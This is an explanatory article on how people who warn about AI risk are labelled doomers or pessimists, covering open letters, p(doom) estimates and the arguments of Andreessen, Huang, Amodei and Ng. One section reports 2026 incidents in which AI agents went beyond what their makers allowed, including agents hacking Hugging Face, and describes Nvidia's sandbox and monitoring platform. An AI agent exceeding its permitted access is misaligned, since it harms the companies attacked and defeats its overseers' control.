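# Why technologists who warn about AI are read as pessimists, and how AI risk and AI optimism appear in public

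## What optimism, pessimism and "doomer" mean in the debate about AI

Since the mid-2010s, technologists and researchers have argued in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe or irreversible harm. Those who say it could (the warners, for short) include university scientists, former employees of AI companies and the chief executives of some companies that build the most capable systems. Newspapers, business rivals and politicians often call them pessimists, alarmists or "doomers", and call their opponents optimists or boosters. These names are a form of framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular judgement. The same person can look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which of their beliefs a reporter selects.

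### The dangers and the warnings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calls a risk existential if it threatens the entire future of humanity. His fuller definition, on the website *Existential Risk*, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if people permanently lost the power to decide their own future.

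Loss of control is a narrower idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It says that experts disagree about how likely this is and how bad it would be. An existential catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example if people used an obedient AI system to build a weapon.

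The main public warnings run as follows.

- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more capable than people might escape human control. Later that year the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both said publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities. The signatories asked for work on keeping AI reliable and beneficial, and wrote about its potential benefits as well as its pitfalls. (The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, was a separate appeal.)
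- **March 2023:** In another open letter, which the institute's head Max Tegmark organised, thousands of people called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Musk was among them, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) recounts.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement one sentence long. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* prints it in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies, both signed.
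- **July 2026:** Employees of AI companies published an open letter of warning.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Amodei then called in an essay for a slower pace of development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him, as reported in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

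The people who signed these texts committed themselves to different things. Anyone who signed the May 2023 sentence had to believe that extinction is likely enough to deserve priority and that people can make it less likely. The sentence included no probability or policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%. The pause letter did contain a policy, which someone who feared extinction could still reject as unworkable. The January 2015 letter was a request for research.

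The warners' firmest opponents are techno-optimists, who hold that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the term for his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as they can, and the online movement that spread in 2023 called itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to Texas Public Radio, its members expect AI to speed up medicine, raise productivity and living standards, and take over dangerous work. The broadcaster distinguishes them from a "tech right" that shares most of these views but adds a nationalist argument against regulation, that rules might let China overtake the United States.

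### Four questions behind two words

When people call someone an optimist about AI, they may be referring to that person's answer to any of four questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how good the outcome would be without one, whether effort can change the odds, and what policy follows. People combine answers to these questions in many ways.

People in the debate put numbers on likelihood, calling their estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Musk usually puts the chance of AI "going bad" at about 10–20%, according to The New York Times. Amodei told an interviewer that the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 25%, according to Axios. These estimates look similar, but "going bad" could include outcomes much less severe than destruction. People also tend to leave out the date by which they expect the catastrophe, and whether their figure assumes that anyone tries to prevent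 it. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, gave two figures: above 50% based on his own impression, and 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within a century. The gap implies that a minority with high estimates pulled up the mean.

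People talk less about how good a good outcome would be, and on that question members of opposing camps can agree. When Amodei gave his 10–25% estimate, he also said that if AI does not destroy humanity, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great." Andreessen also expects something close to utopia. The two men disagree sharply about danger and regulation, but both would seem wildly optimistic to someone who thinks of AI as better office software.

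Whether effort can change the odds is also a separate question. A surgeon may tell a patient that the disease will probably kill him without an operation, and still be quite confident that the operation will work. Someone can also think that a catastrophe is very unlikely but that nobody could stop it if it came.

People's policy views depend on all of these answers and on their beliefs about governments, companies and rival countries. Someone who sees a high risk of catastrophe might oppose a national pause because she expects less careful developers abroad to take the lead. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction might still want strict rules because of fraud or job losses.

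In a hypothetical example, Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that AI leads to catastrophe and an 80% chance that it leads to great abundance, and she wants safety rules. Martin puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, expects modest benefits otherwise, and wants no rules.

Martin is plainly more optimistic about the likelihood of a good outcome. Ruth is more optimistic about how good it could be, since she gives four-to-one odds that the world will see an abundance Martin does not expect at all. She also believes effort can help, because safety rules would be pointless if nothing could lower the 20% risk she sees. Martin's view of effort is unclear, since he may think safety rules are useless or only unnecessary. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" are not much help on policy, because Ruth is optimistic that governments can write rules that work and Martin is optimistic that companies can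 manage without them.

One could try to settle who is more optimistic overall by adding the answers up. Let today's world count as zero, great abundance as a gain of 100 and modest benefits as a gain of 10, and let catastrophe be a loss of size C. (All the values are arbitrary.) The expected values are then:

- Ruth: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × C
- Martin: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × C

If catastrophe is as bad as abundance is good, C is 100. Ruth's future is then worth 60 and Martin's 8.9, so Ruth's outlook is far brighter. If C is 1,000, perhaps because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, Ruth's figure drops to −120 and Martin's to −0.1. Their figures are equal when C is about 369. Which of them is more optimistic therefore depends on how bad extinction is, and neither has stated a view on that. The calculation also shows how Ruth's desire for abundance leads her to want rules.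 With C at 1,000, rules that cut her risk from 20% to 5% would raise her figure from −120 to +45, provided they reduced the abundance only slightly.

News organisations that sort people into camps have to choose one of the four questions, and their choices vary. In September 2026, The New York Times sorted executives by policy, with Amodei under "slow down" and Altman and Musk under "shifted". It put Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in the middle, although he had publicly supported Amodei's essay and describes his own view as cautious optimism. Texas Public Radio calls the effective accelerationists' worldview "aggressively optimistic", which describes both their expectations and their policy.

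The online essay *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the debate into three sides: Boosters, such as Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun; Doomers, such as Bostrom; and Realists, such as the researchers Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, many of whom think the claims made for AI are vastly overblown. Doomers and Realists both see under-regulation as a bigger threat than over-regulation, and Boosters disagree. But Doomers and Realists differ on whether AI will match human abilities across the board within five years, because Realists doubt that the technology is anywhere near that powerful. Realists could fairly be called pessimists about present harms, but the label would be badly misleading about their views on extinction.

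### The senses of "doomer"

"Doomer" sounds more precise than "pessimist", but people use it more loosely. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, written by a team of specialists and volunteers, separates several views that can earn someone the name. Some people think AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it; the standard example is the signatories of the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. Another view is that extinction is inevitable and trying to prevent it is a waste of time, though hardly anyone in the AI debate believes this, according to the same explanation.

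"Plausible" and "probable" are far enough apart that Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed four new terms for people's estimates of the chance of doom. People who put it below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists". From about 2% to 20% they would be "AGI-wary", from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) On this scale, Martin is a fractionalist, Ruth is exactly on the boundary between wary and alarmed, and Amodei's range extends to both sides of that boundary. Bensinger has separate terms for what people want done, because an estimate of the risk does not determine a policy.

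Journalists rarely make such distinctions. The Standard's list of doomers includes both Amodei, whose company is preparing to sell its shares to the public, and Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) uses the same two camps in its headline and contrasts Amodei's warning with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who considers it nonsense.

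Hostile writers use "doomer" even more broadly. *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an article in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, divides doomers into a "hardcore" camp that would halt AI development entirely and a "corporate" camp around Anthropic that would manage it. According to the newsletter, both camps are convinced that they should be in charge. Used this way, the word is an accusation about power and has little to do with a doomer's estimate of the risk.

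Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to an article for *MIT Technology Review*, lists recent setbacks for the doomers, including talk of an AI bubble and the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Slow progress should be good news for anyone who fears extinction. It counts as a setback only because doomers have also staked their credibility on AI becoming extremely powerful, a belief they share with the accelerationists.

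In the debate about climate change, "doomer" usually has only the fatalistic meaning. In the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), the climate scientist Michael Mann applies it to people who believe that the Arctic has already released too much methane for humanity to escape extinction-level warming. *I have no future* (2025), an article in *Environmental Sociology*, describes climate doomism as the belief that it is too late to act and that breakdown is inevitable. The survey in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, which had 1,431 respondents in 2025, uses the word for people who believe that climate action no longer matters. About 11–12% of respondents described themselves that way, while Canadians on average guessed that 42% of the population would.

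The usage is somewhat loose. Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, also describe "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. They count the climate scientist James Hansen as a soft doomist, even though he has not given up and proposes a drastic remedy, engineering the climate directly.

Mann warns of grave danger from climate change, says there is still time to act, and blames doomers for talking people into inaction. Most newspapers would call a scientist who took the same position on AI a doomer. A reader who learned the word from climate coverage will probably picture someone resigned to the end of the world, even though every warning in the chronology above was an appeal for action.

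### Whether the ordinary words are clear enough

Some participants in the debate find all these distinctions evasive. They say everyone understands that an AI optimist thinks AI will go well and an AI pessimist thinks it will go badly. Nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-five chance of crashing, they argue, and a passenger who gave those odds would not be called an optimist for praising the destination. They add that "pessimistic" accurately describes communities where high estimates of catastrophe are normal, whether or not the members like the word. They also point out that a movement that spends large sums on influencing governments cannot expect its opponents to have no name for it.

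Much of this is fair. A 20% chance of catastrophe is dreadful. When people who warn about AI respond to being called pessimists by talking about cures for disease, they change the subject from how likely catastrophe is to the benefits of AI. The complaint about names is also reasonable, since AISafety.info concedes that no alternative to "AI doomer" has caught on.

But the plain definition makes Ruth an optimist, since she thinks AI will probably go well, by four to one, and that is surely not what its defenders mean. To call her a pessimist, they need a threshold below 50% for the chance of a bad outcome, and ordinary English does not supply one. A 5% threshold would make the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey a pessimist, while requiring more than 50% would exclude most of the famous people who warn about AI.

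"Optimism" also names a temperament that people generally admire. A cheerful, energetic person can believe the odds are poor, and a gloomy one can think AI quite safe. When the same word describes both mood and estimate, a low estimate of the danger gains some of the credit people give to a hopeful character, and a high one can sound like a personal failing, though temperament has no bearing on whether the estimate is right.

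## The case that the warnings are alarmism

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies to speed up innovation, gave its annual Luddite Award to the people who had been warning about AI. ITIF had started the mock prize for obstructing technology a year earlier, and named it after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early 19th century. People who regard the warnings as alarmism have made much the same argument ever since. They say that AI will do enormous good, that fear delays the good, and that the feared catastrophe comes more from films than from engineering.

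### The Luddite Award for 2015

ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December and invited the public to vote online. One entry was for "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Another was for people seeking a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The rest had little to do with AI and included states that limited automatic licence plate readers, governments that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing, a campaign against genetically modified food, and Ohio's ban on red light cameras.

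ITIF announced that the alarmists came first after a month of voting, with 27% of the vote. An even split among the ten nominees would have given each 10%, so the win was clear, but almost three-quarters of voters chose another nominee. Anyone who wanted to could vote, so the result is a poor guide to public opinion.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, justified the award by saying that alarm distracts people from the benefits of AI and "spooks policymakers and the public", who may then support less research, development and adoption. He conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk did. But he complained that remarks such as Musk's about "summoning the demon" encouraged a hostility to technology that was already spreading.

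The concession fits poorly with the name of the prize. ITIF defines a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies, according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence to killer robots* (2015). But the open letter of January 2015, which Musk and Hawking had signed, asked for research. The definition fits the campaign for a weapons ban much better, but that campaign was a different nominee. Newspaper readers could easily miss the difference. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, treated the letter against autonomous weapons as one of the warnings that had won the prize.

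*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a February 2016 reply in ACM Ubiquity, calls the label a dishonest way to cut off debate. It asks whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or of the agreement that removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were Luddites too. The writer shares ITIF's irritation with unfounded scares, such as those about vaccines, but thinks the honest response is to show where they go wrong. He also recalls that ITIF's main award for 2014 went to the states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had therefore defended Musk's company as an innovator the year before it counted Musk among the offenders.

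This reply succeeds as an objection to the word "Luddite", and Atkinson had already half conceded that point. But it does not address his claim about effects, because someone who builds technology can still frighten other people away from it.

### What delay costs

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the boldest version of the case that the warnings are alarmism. In June 2023 he published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" because, he said on a podcast, a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He published a manifesto that October.

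In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth. He thinks technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited. AI matters most to him because he sees it as a "universal problem solver". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

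"Murder" is a strange word for a death that nobody intended, but Andreessen's argument does not need it. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug, the patients who die in that year never learn that it would have saved them, and newspapers don't report their deaths. If the regulator approves a bad drug, everybody hears about the victims. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow, and Andreessen thinks that people who debate AI make the same mistake on a larger scale.

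His main historical example is nuclear power. He blames its failure to spread on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He considers this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The example makes his case much stronger because it suggests that a pause meant to last months could last decades.

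Critics responded to Andreessen quickly. A commentator for Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, which are no more theoretical than the lives it might save, and doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. A writer at 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since most people like technology in general. Andreessen has the better argument on whether anyone wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The pause letter of March 2023 covered the most advanced systems, whatever their use, and would have included a general system that was very good at medicine.

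The question about lives that AI could end is harder for him, and some rough arithmetic shows why. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths (the fraction is invented). A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only lives, the delay is worth its price if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

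6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If AI would prevent every death in the world, the threshold is still only 0.75 points.

Martin, the man in the earlier example who put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, should therefore accept a year's delay if it would remove more than 7.5% of the risk he sees. If AI would end death altogether, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of that risk. Even then, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it would remove more than 7.5% of the risk.

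Both sides of this comparison involve irreversible losses, because the people who die during a delay can't be brought back. But after a delay there are still people left to receive the cures, while extinction ends the benefits of AI along with everything else. The difference is even larger if future generations count.

The nuclear example is important because the threshold depends heavily on the length of the delay. At 6 million lives a year, a century without AI would mean 600 million lives lost, and the threshold would rise to 7.5 percentage points. But most of those 600 million have not been born yet. Anyone who counts them must also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, which lowers the threshold again.

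The argument from delayed benefits requires only that delay would barely reduce the risk. That could be true because the risk is tiny to begin with, or because a pause would be useless or would even make AI more dangerous. A techno-optimist who believes a pause wouldn't help can accept a fairly high estimate of the risk of catastrophe and still want to go fast.

Defenders of speed also reasonably object to this kind of arithmetic. When 8 billion lives are at stake, almost any invented probability will justify almost any delay, and people could use the same method against any new technology that somebody imagines ending the world. They can fairly ask for evidence that the risk exists and that a pause would reduce it. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would show it to be false.

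### Whether the danger comes from fiction

Andreessen's own estimate appears to be close to zero. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so, and that AI has no such history. In the essay itself, on the website of his firm a16z, he also writes that people own and control AI "like any other technology". In the manifesto he traces the fear to the myth of Prometheus, which he sees retold in "Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator".

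The list is odd because it includes J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist whose laboratory built a real bomb. A fear can resemble an old story and still be about something that exists. But the resemblance is a reason for caution. If people find a scenario convincing partly because they have seen it in films, their confidence is weaker evidence for it.

The charge of a category error would be a serious objection to anyone who thought that AI would come to hate people or struggle for survival as an animal does. Loss of control requires neither, since a system could pursue a badly chosen goal without any feelings about humanity. Andreessen's claim that people control AI is more relevant, but he assumes what the warners doubt.

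Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, bases his argument more on how far away the dangerous technology is. In No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), a podcast interview from January, he discusses "God AI", by which he means a system that understands human language, genomes, molecules and physics supremely well. He thinks it may exist someday, but on "biblical" or "galactic" timescales, and that no researcher has any reasonable ability to build it now. He concludes that governments should not make policy for it.

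In September he told CBS News that "there is 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He called the predictions "irresponsible", the word Mark Zuckerberg had used in 2017 about warnings like Musk's.

If the risk were zero, that would settle the argument about delay, because a pause could not reduce it. But Huang's figure covers only the years to 2030, so someone could accept it and still worry about 2035. It is also hard to see how anyone could know that the risk is 0% and not, say, 0.5%. Under the assumptions above, a 0.5% risk would justify a year's delay if the delay removed about a sixth of that risk.

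Huang also argues that slowing down makes AI less safe. He says in the podcast that people wanted the industry to slow down two years earlier, but companies invested aggressively instead and made AI better at reasoning and at tying its answers to verifiable facts. He compares AI to a car, whose safety begins with its working as advertised. He adds that as AI becomes cheaper, developers will be able to have many other AI systems, perhaps millions, monitor each one.

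This is probably the best technical argument on his side, since nobody can learn to make a machine safe without building versions of it. It works well for the faults he mentions. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it and can see whether they have succeeded. People who warn about AI worry about systems that perform very well while doing something nobody wanted. Better performance could make that problem worse, because a more capable system is better at getting round restrictions. Monitoring by other AI systems could help if the monitors do not share the faults of the system they watch.

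### Whether fear keeps money and people away

On this view, alarm does harm beyond prompting formal pauses. Huang says in the podcast that "doomer" talk hurts people, industry and governments. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him arguing that when 90% of the messages are about the end of the world, they scare people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. If he is right, the warnings defeat their own purpose. In July he told Axios, in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was a greater danger than the catastrophes in the warnings.

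Huang's most concrete example is about careers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports an interview in which he says the warnings will have done harm if they persuade young graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needs more engineers than ever. He says in the podcast that Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI would take over the reading of medical scans and advised people not to become radiologists. AI spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists rose. Huang's explanation is that reading scans is a task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease, and that hospitals that could read more scans treated more patients and hired more doctors.

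This expert forecast could have done real damage, and it should make people wary of confident predictions from eminent scientists, but it is a forecast about jobs. Huang combines three claims when he complains of scaremongering: that AI threatens humanity's existence, that it will destroy democracy, and that it will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. A student who avoids programming is probably reacting to the claim about jobs, since few people would choose radiology over software because they expected human extinction.

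The effect on investment is harder to find. Atkinson worried in 2016 that panic would discourage it. Ten years and many warnings later, demand for AI chips had raised Nvidia's value to nearly $5 trillion, according to Landymore in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but the industry shows no sign of being short of money. Fear could still have reduced adoption by ordinary companies or led to worse laws, even while investors remained enthusiastic.

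### Why well-informed people might be wrong

Anyone who calls the warnings alarmism has to explain why so many people who know the technology well have signed them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, offers one explanation in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch.

Part of the case is that people who warn about AI can gain from doing so. Companies that train large models have lobbied for rules that burden their competitors, and other critics have developed this charge of regulatory capture further. Some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims also bring cheap publicity, and they let companies present themselves as the safe alternative and politicians present themselves as saviours. People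 who help companies comply with safety rules gain business if lawmakers pass more of them.

Ng's letter also describes how a sincere person could drift towards extreme views. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise, and then makes a stronger one. After a few such steps, they find it difficult to turn back because they want to be consistent with what they have already said.

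Ng's point that danger attracts investors contradicts Atkinson and Huang's argument that fear drives investment away. Perhaps fear attracts money to the few companies that build the most powerful systems and discourages everyone else, but that is a narrower claim than theirs.

Ng writes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight. By that standard, his letter is no evidence that the risk is small. It is a good reply to the claim that the danger must be real because so many experts believe in it, since experts' beliefs are weaker evidence if praise and money helped to form them. The same explanation applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Huang, whose company sells more chips when AI grows quickly, said in September that the warners "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he admitted he did not know what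 these were.

### How holders of this view responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had gone beyond what their makers allowed. In the best-known case, in July, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hong (2026) describes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* how Huang treated such incidents as a problem for engineers. On 28 September Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform. One part, OpenShell, confines each agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate processors. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its boundary.

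Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, said the company's new platform "could have stopped the breach" if AI companies had been using it when they evaluated their models. Nvidia sells the platform, and Boitano qualified his claim with "from what we know". Still, the response fits what Huang said earlier in the year. The incidents did real damage but came nowhere near ending the world, and engineers proposed a remedy within months. Huang also wants governments to hold companies to existing laws before writing new ones for AI.

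Huang has a political ally in Donald Trump, who phoned him during a presentation to call AI doomerism "a hoax". Huang's own position is considerably milder. He has called safety "paramount", and he told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Dario Amodei of Anthropic could accept that statement, but the two disagree about how fast the industry should go and who should decide, since Amodei wants independent evaluators and international cooperation.

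The incidents weaken Andreessen's assurance that people control AI like any other technology, because no company would need to sell a system that catches disobedient agents if agents always obeyed. The incidents weaken Huang's case less, since a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe humanity cannot recover from.

At a G20 event in September, Huang said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Cars became safer partly because engineers studied crashes, and the same method suits hacked companies, fraud and faulty software. A few years ago, an AI agent breaking into another company during a test would have counted as a hypothetical harm, so a government following Huang's rule would have acted only after it happened. Hugging Face, the company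 broken into, could recover. After extinction, nobody would be left to study what went wrong or to act on it, so the rule is safe only if extinction is about as unlikely as Huang says, or if acting earlier would not have helped.

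## The case that those who warn are optimists about technology

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with Marc Andreessen that slow medical progress kills people. Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half its patients. Within four years, a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases. Amodei brings up this death when people call him a doomer. He and others who warn about AI say they expect more good from it than most people do, and that the worst mistake would be to lose that good through carelessness.

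### Amodei's answer to the word "doomer"

Alex Kantrowitz, a journalist who writes the newsletter Big Technology, interviewed Amodei in July 2025, when Amodei was quarrelling with much of his industry. Amodei had predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, opposed a proposal to block AI regulation for ten years, and asked for controls on chip exports to China. Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips, had said Amodei believed that AI was "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

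The word "doomer" made him angry too, especially when people added that he wanted to slow things down. He told Kantrowitz that his father had died because cures came a few years too late, so he understood what the technology was worth. The death also led him to switch from theoretical physics to biology as a graduate student, and he later studied proteins in and around tumours. That work convinced him that biology was "beyond human scale" and that understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers. He came to think AI could do their work.

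His history is good evidence that he sincerely wants the benefits, but it is an awkward argument for caution because it shows the harm delay can do. The patients who died in those four years are the kind of victims Andreessen has in mind. In 2025 Amodei offered a way to reconcile that history with his caution, saying he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". By his reasoning, if companies dealt with the dangers as they went along, nobody would have to stop them later.

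Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei also claimed he and Anthropic had often explained the benefits of AI better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. Amodei called some doomers "intellectually and morally unserious" and their argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Although the article is about his objection to the label, it makes his forecast much gloomier by saying he had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, when he had said half of the entry-level ones.

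### What his essays on benefits and risks claim

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes what the world might look like if everything goes right. It assumes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

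His most detailed argument is about biology. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. He therefore thinks that far more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doesn't expect an instant transformation, because cells still take time to grow and clinical trials take years.

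Some of Amodei's views resemble Andreessen's. He says regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, and he thinks bureaucracy in clinical trials causes unnecessary delay.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats the definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere around 2027. He gives five answers:

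- The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own.
- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth radically.
- The speed of change might destabilise society in ways that are hard to foresee.

Axios presented the essay as "Anthropic's warning to the world", but Amodei begins it by telling people who discuss AI risks to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for both a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks and the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling. He says that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good".

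The hopes and fears in these essays depend on the same forecast of how capable AI will become. AI that can do the work of millions of brilliant biologists could cure diseases and also design new ones. Someone who thinks AI will remain a modest office tool has reason to doubt both essays, and Amodei admits that progress may be slower than he expects. But a reader who accepts the forecast can't easily believe in the cures and dismiss the dangers as science fiction.

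Amodei gives several reasons for talking more about risks than benefits. He thinks market forces will produce many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also worries that company heads who praise AI sound like propagandists or prophets, and that visions of radical futures often read like fantasy. These reasons are sensible, but the public hears a lot about danger from him because he has chosen to emphasize it.

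### The exchange with Gavin Baker

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained about this on the "All-In" podcast and on X, saying that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel a backlash in the United States, particularly against data centres. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that Amodei had "lost the argument" on AI regulation and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Baker also repeated what "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said about Anthropic's future. David Sacks, the podcast's co-host, pointed out that Amodei did not address that account in his reply.

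In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei denied that his messages had been disproportionately negative and said they were "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He said he had written *Machines of Loving Grace* because he felt the industry was not offering an inspiring picture of how AI could improve the world (summarised in Cadena 3's *Dario Amodei, CEO de Anthropic, advierte que la desconfianza es el verdadero*).

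Amodei accepted Baker's point that AI is unpopular and considered this a serious problem, but he did not think that he or other AI leaders had caused most of the hostility by warning about risks. Willison (2026), a software developer, copied part of the reply to his blog, including Amodei's full explanation. Amodei describes "a crisis of trust" going back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of always looking for new ways to cheat them. The headline of Ma (2026), *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, presents this as an admission, although Amodei offered it as a defence.

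In the same reply, Amodei rejected the idea of a cheerful marketing campaign. He thought the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people considered deceptive, and that only an actual cure would change their minds. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who says she disagrees with Amodei on most things, agreed with him about cancer. She added that people imagine smarter models will lead directly to cures, when much of the necessary data and infrastructure is missing.

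The two men also disagreed about regulation. Amodei accused Baker of offering a false choice between spreading AI widely without rules and using rules to concentrate it in a few companies. He said many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He wanted Anthropic's proposals to put the largest AI companies at a disadvantage and favour smaller competitors.

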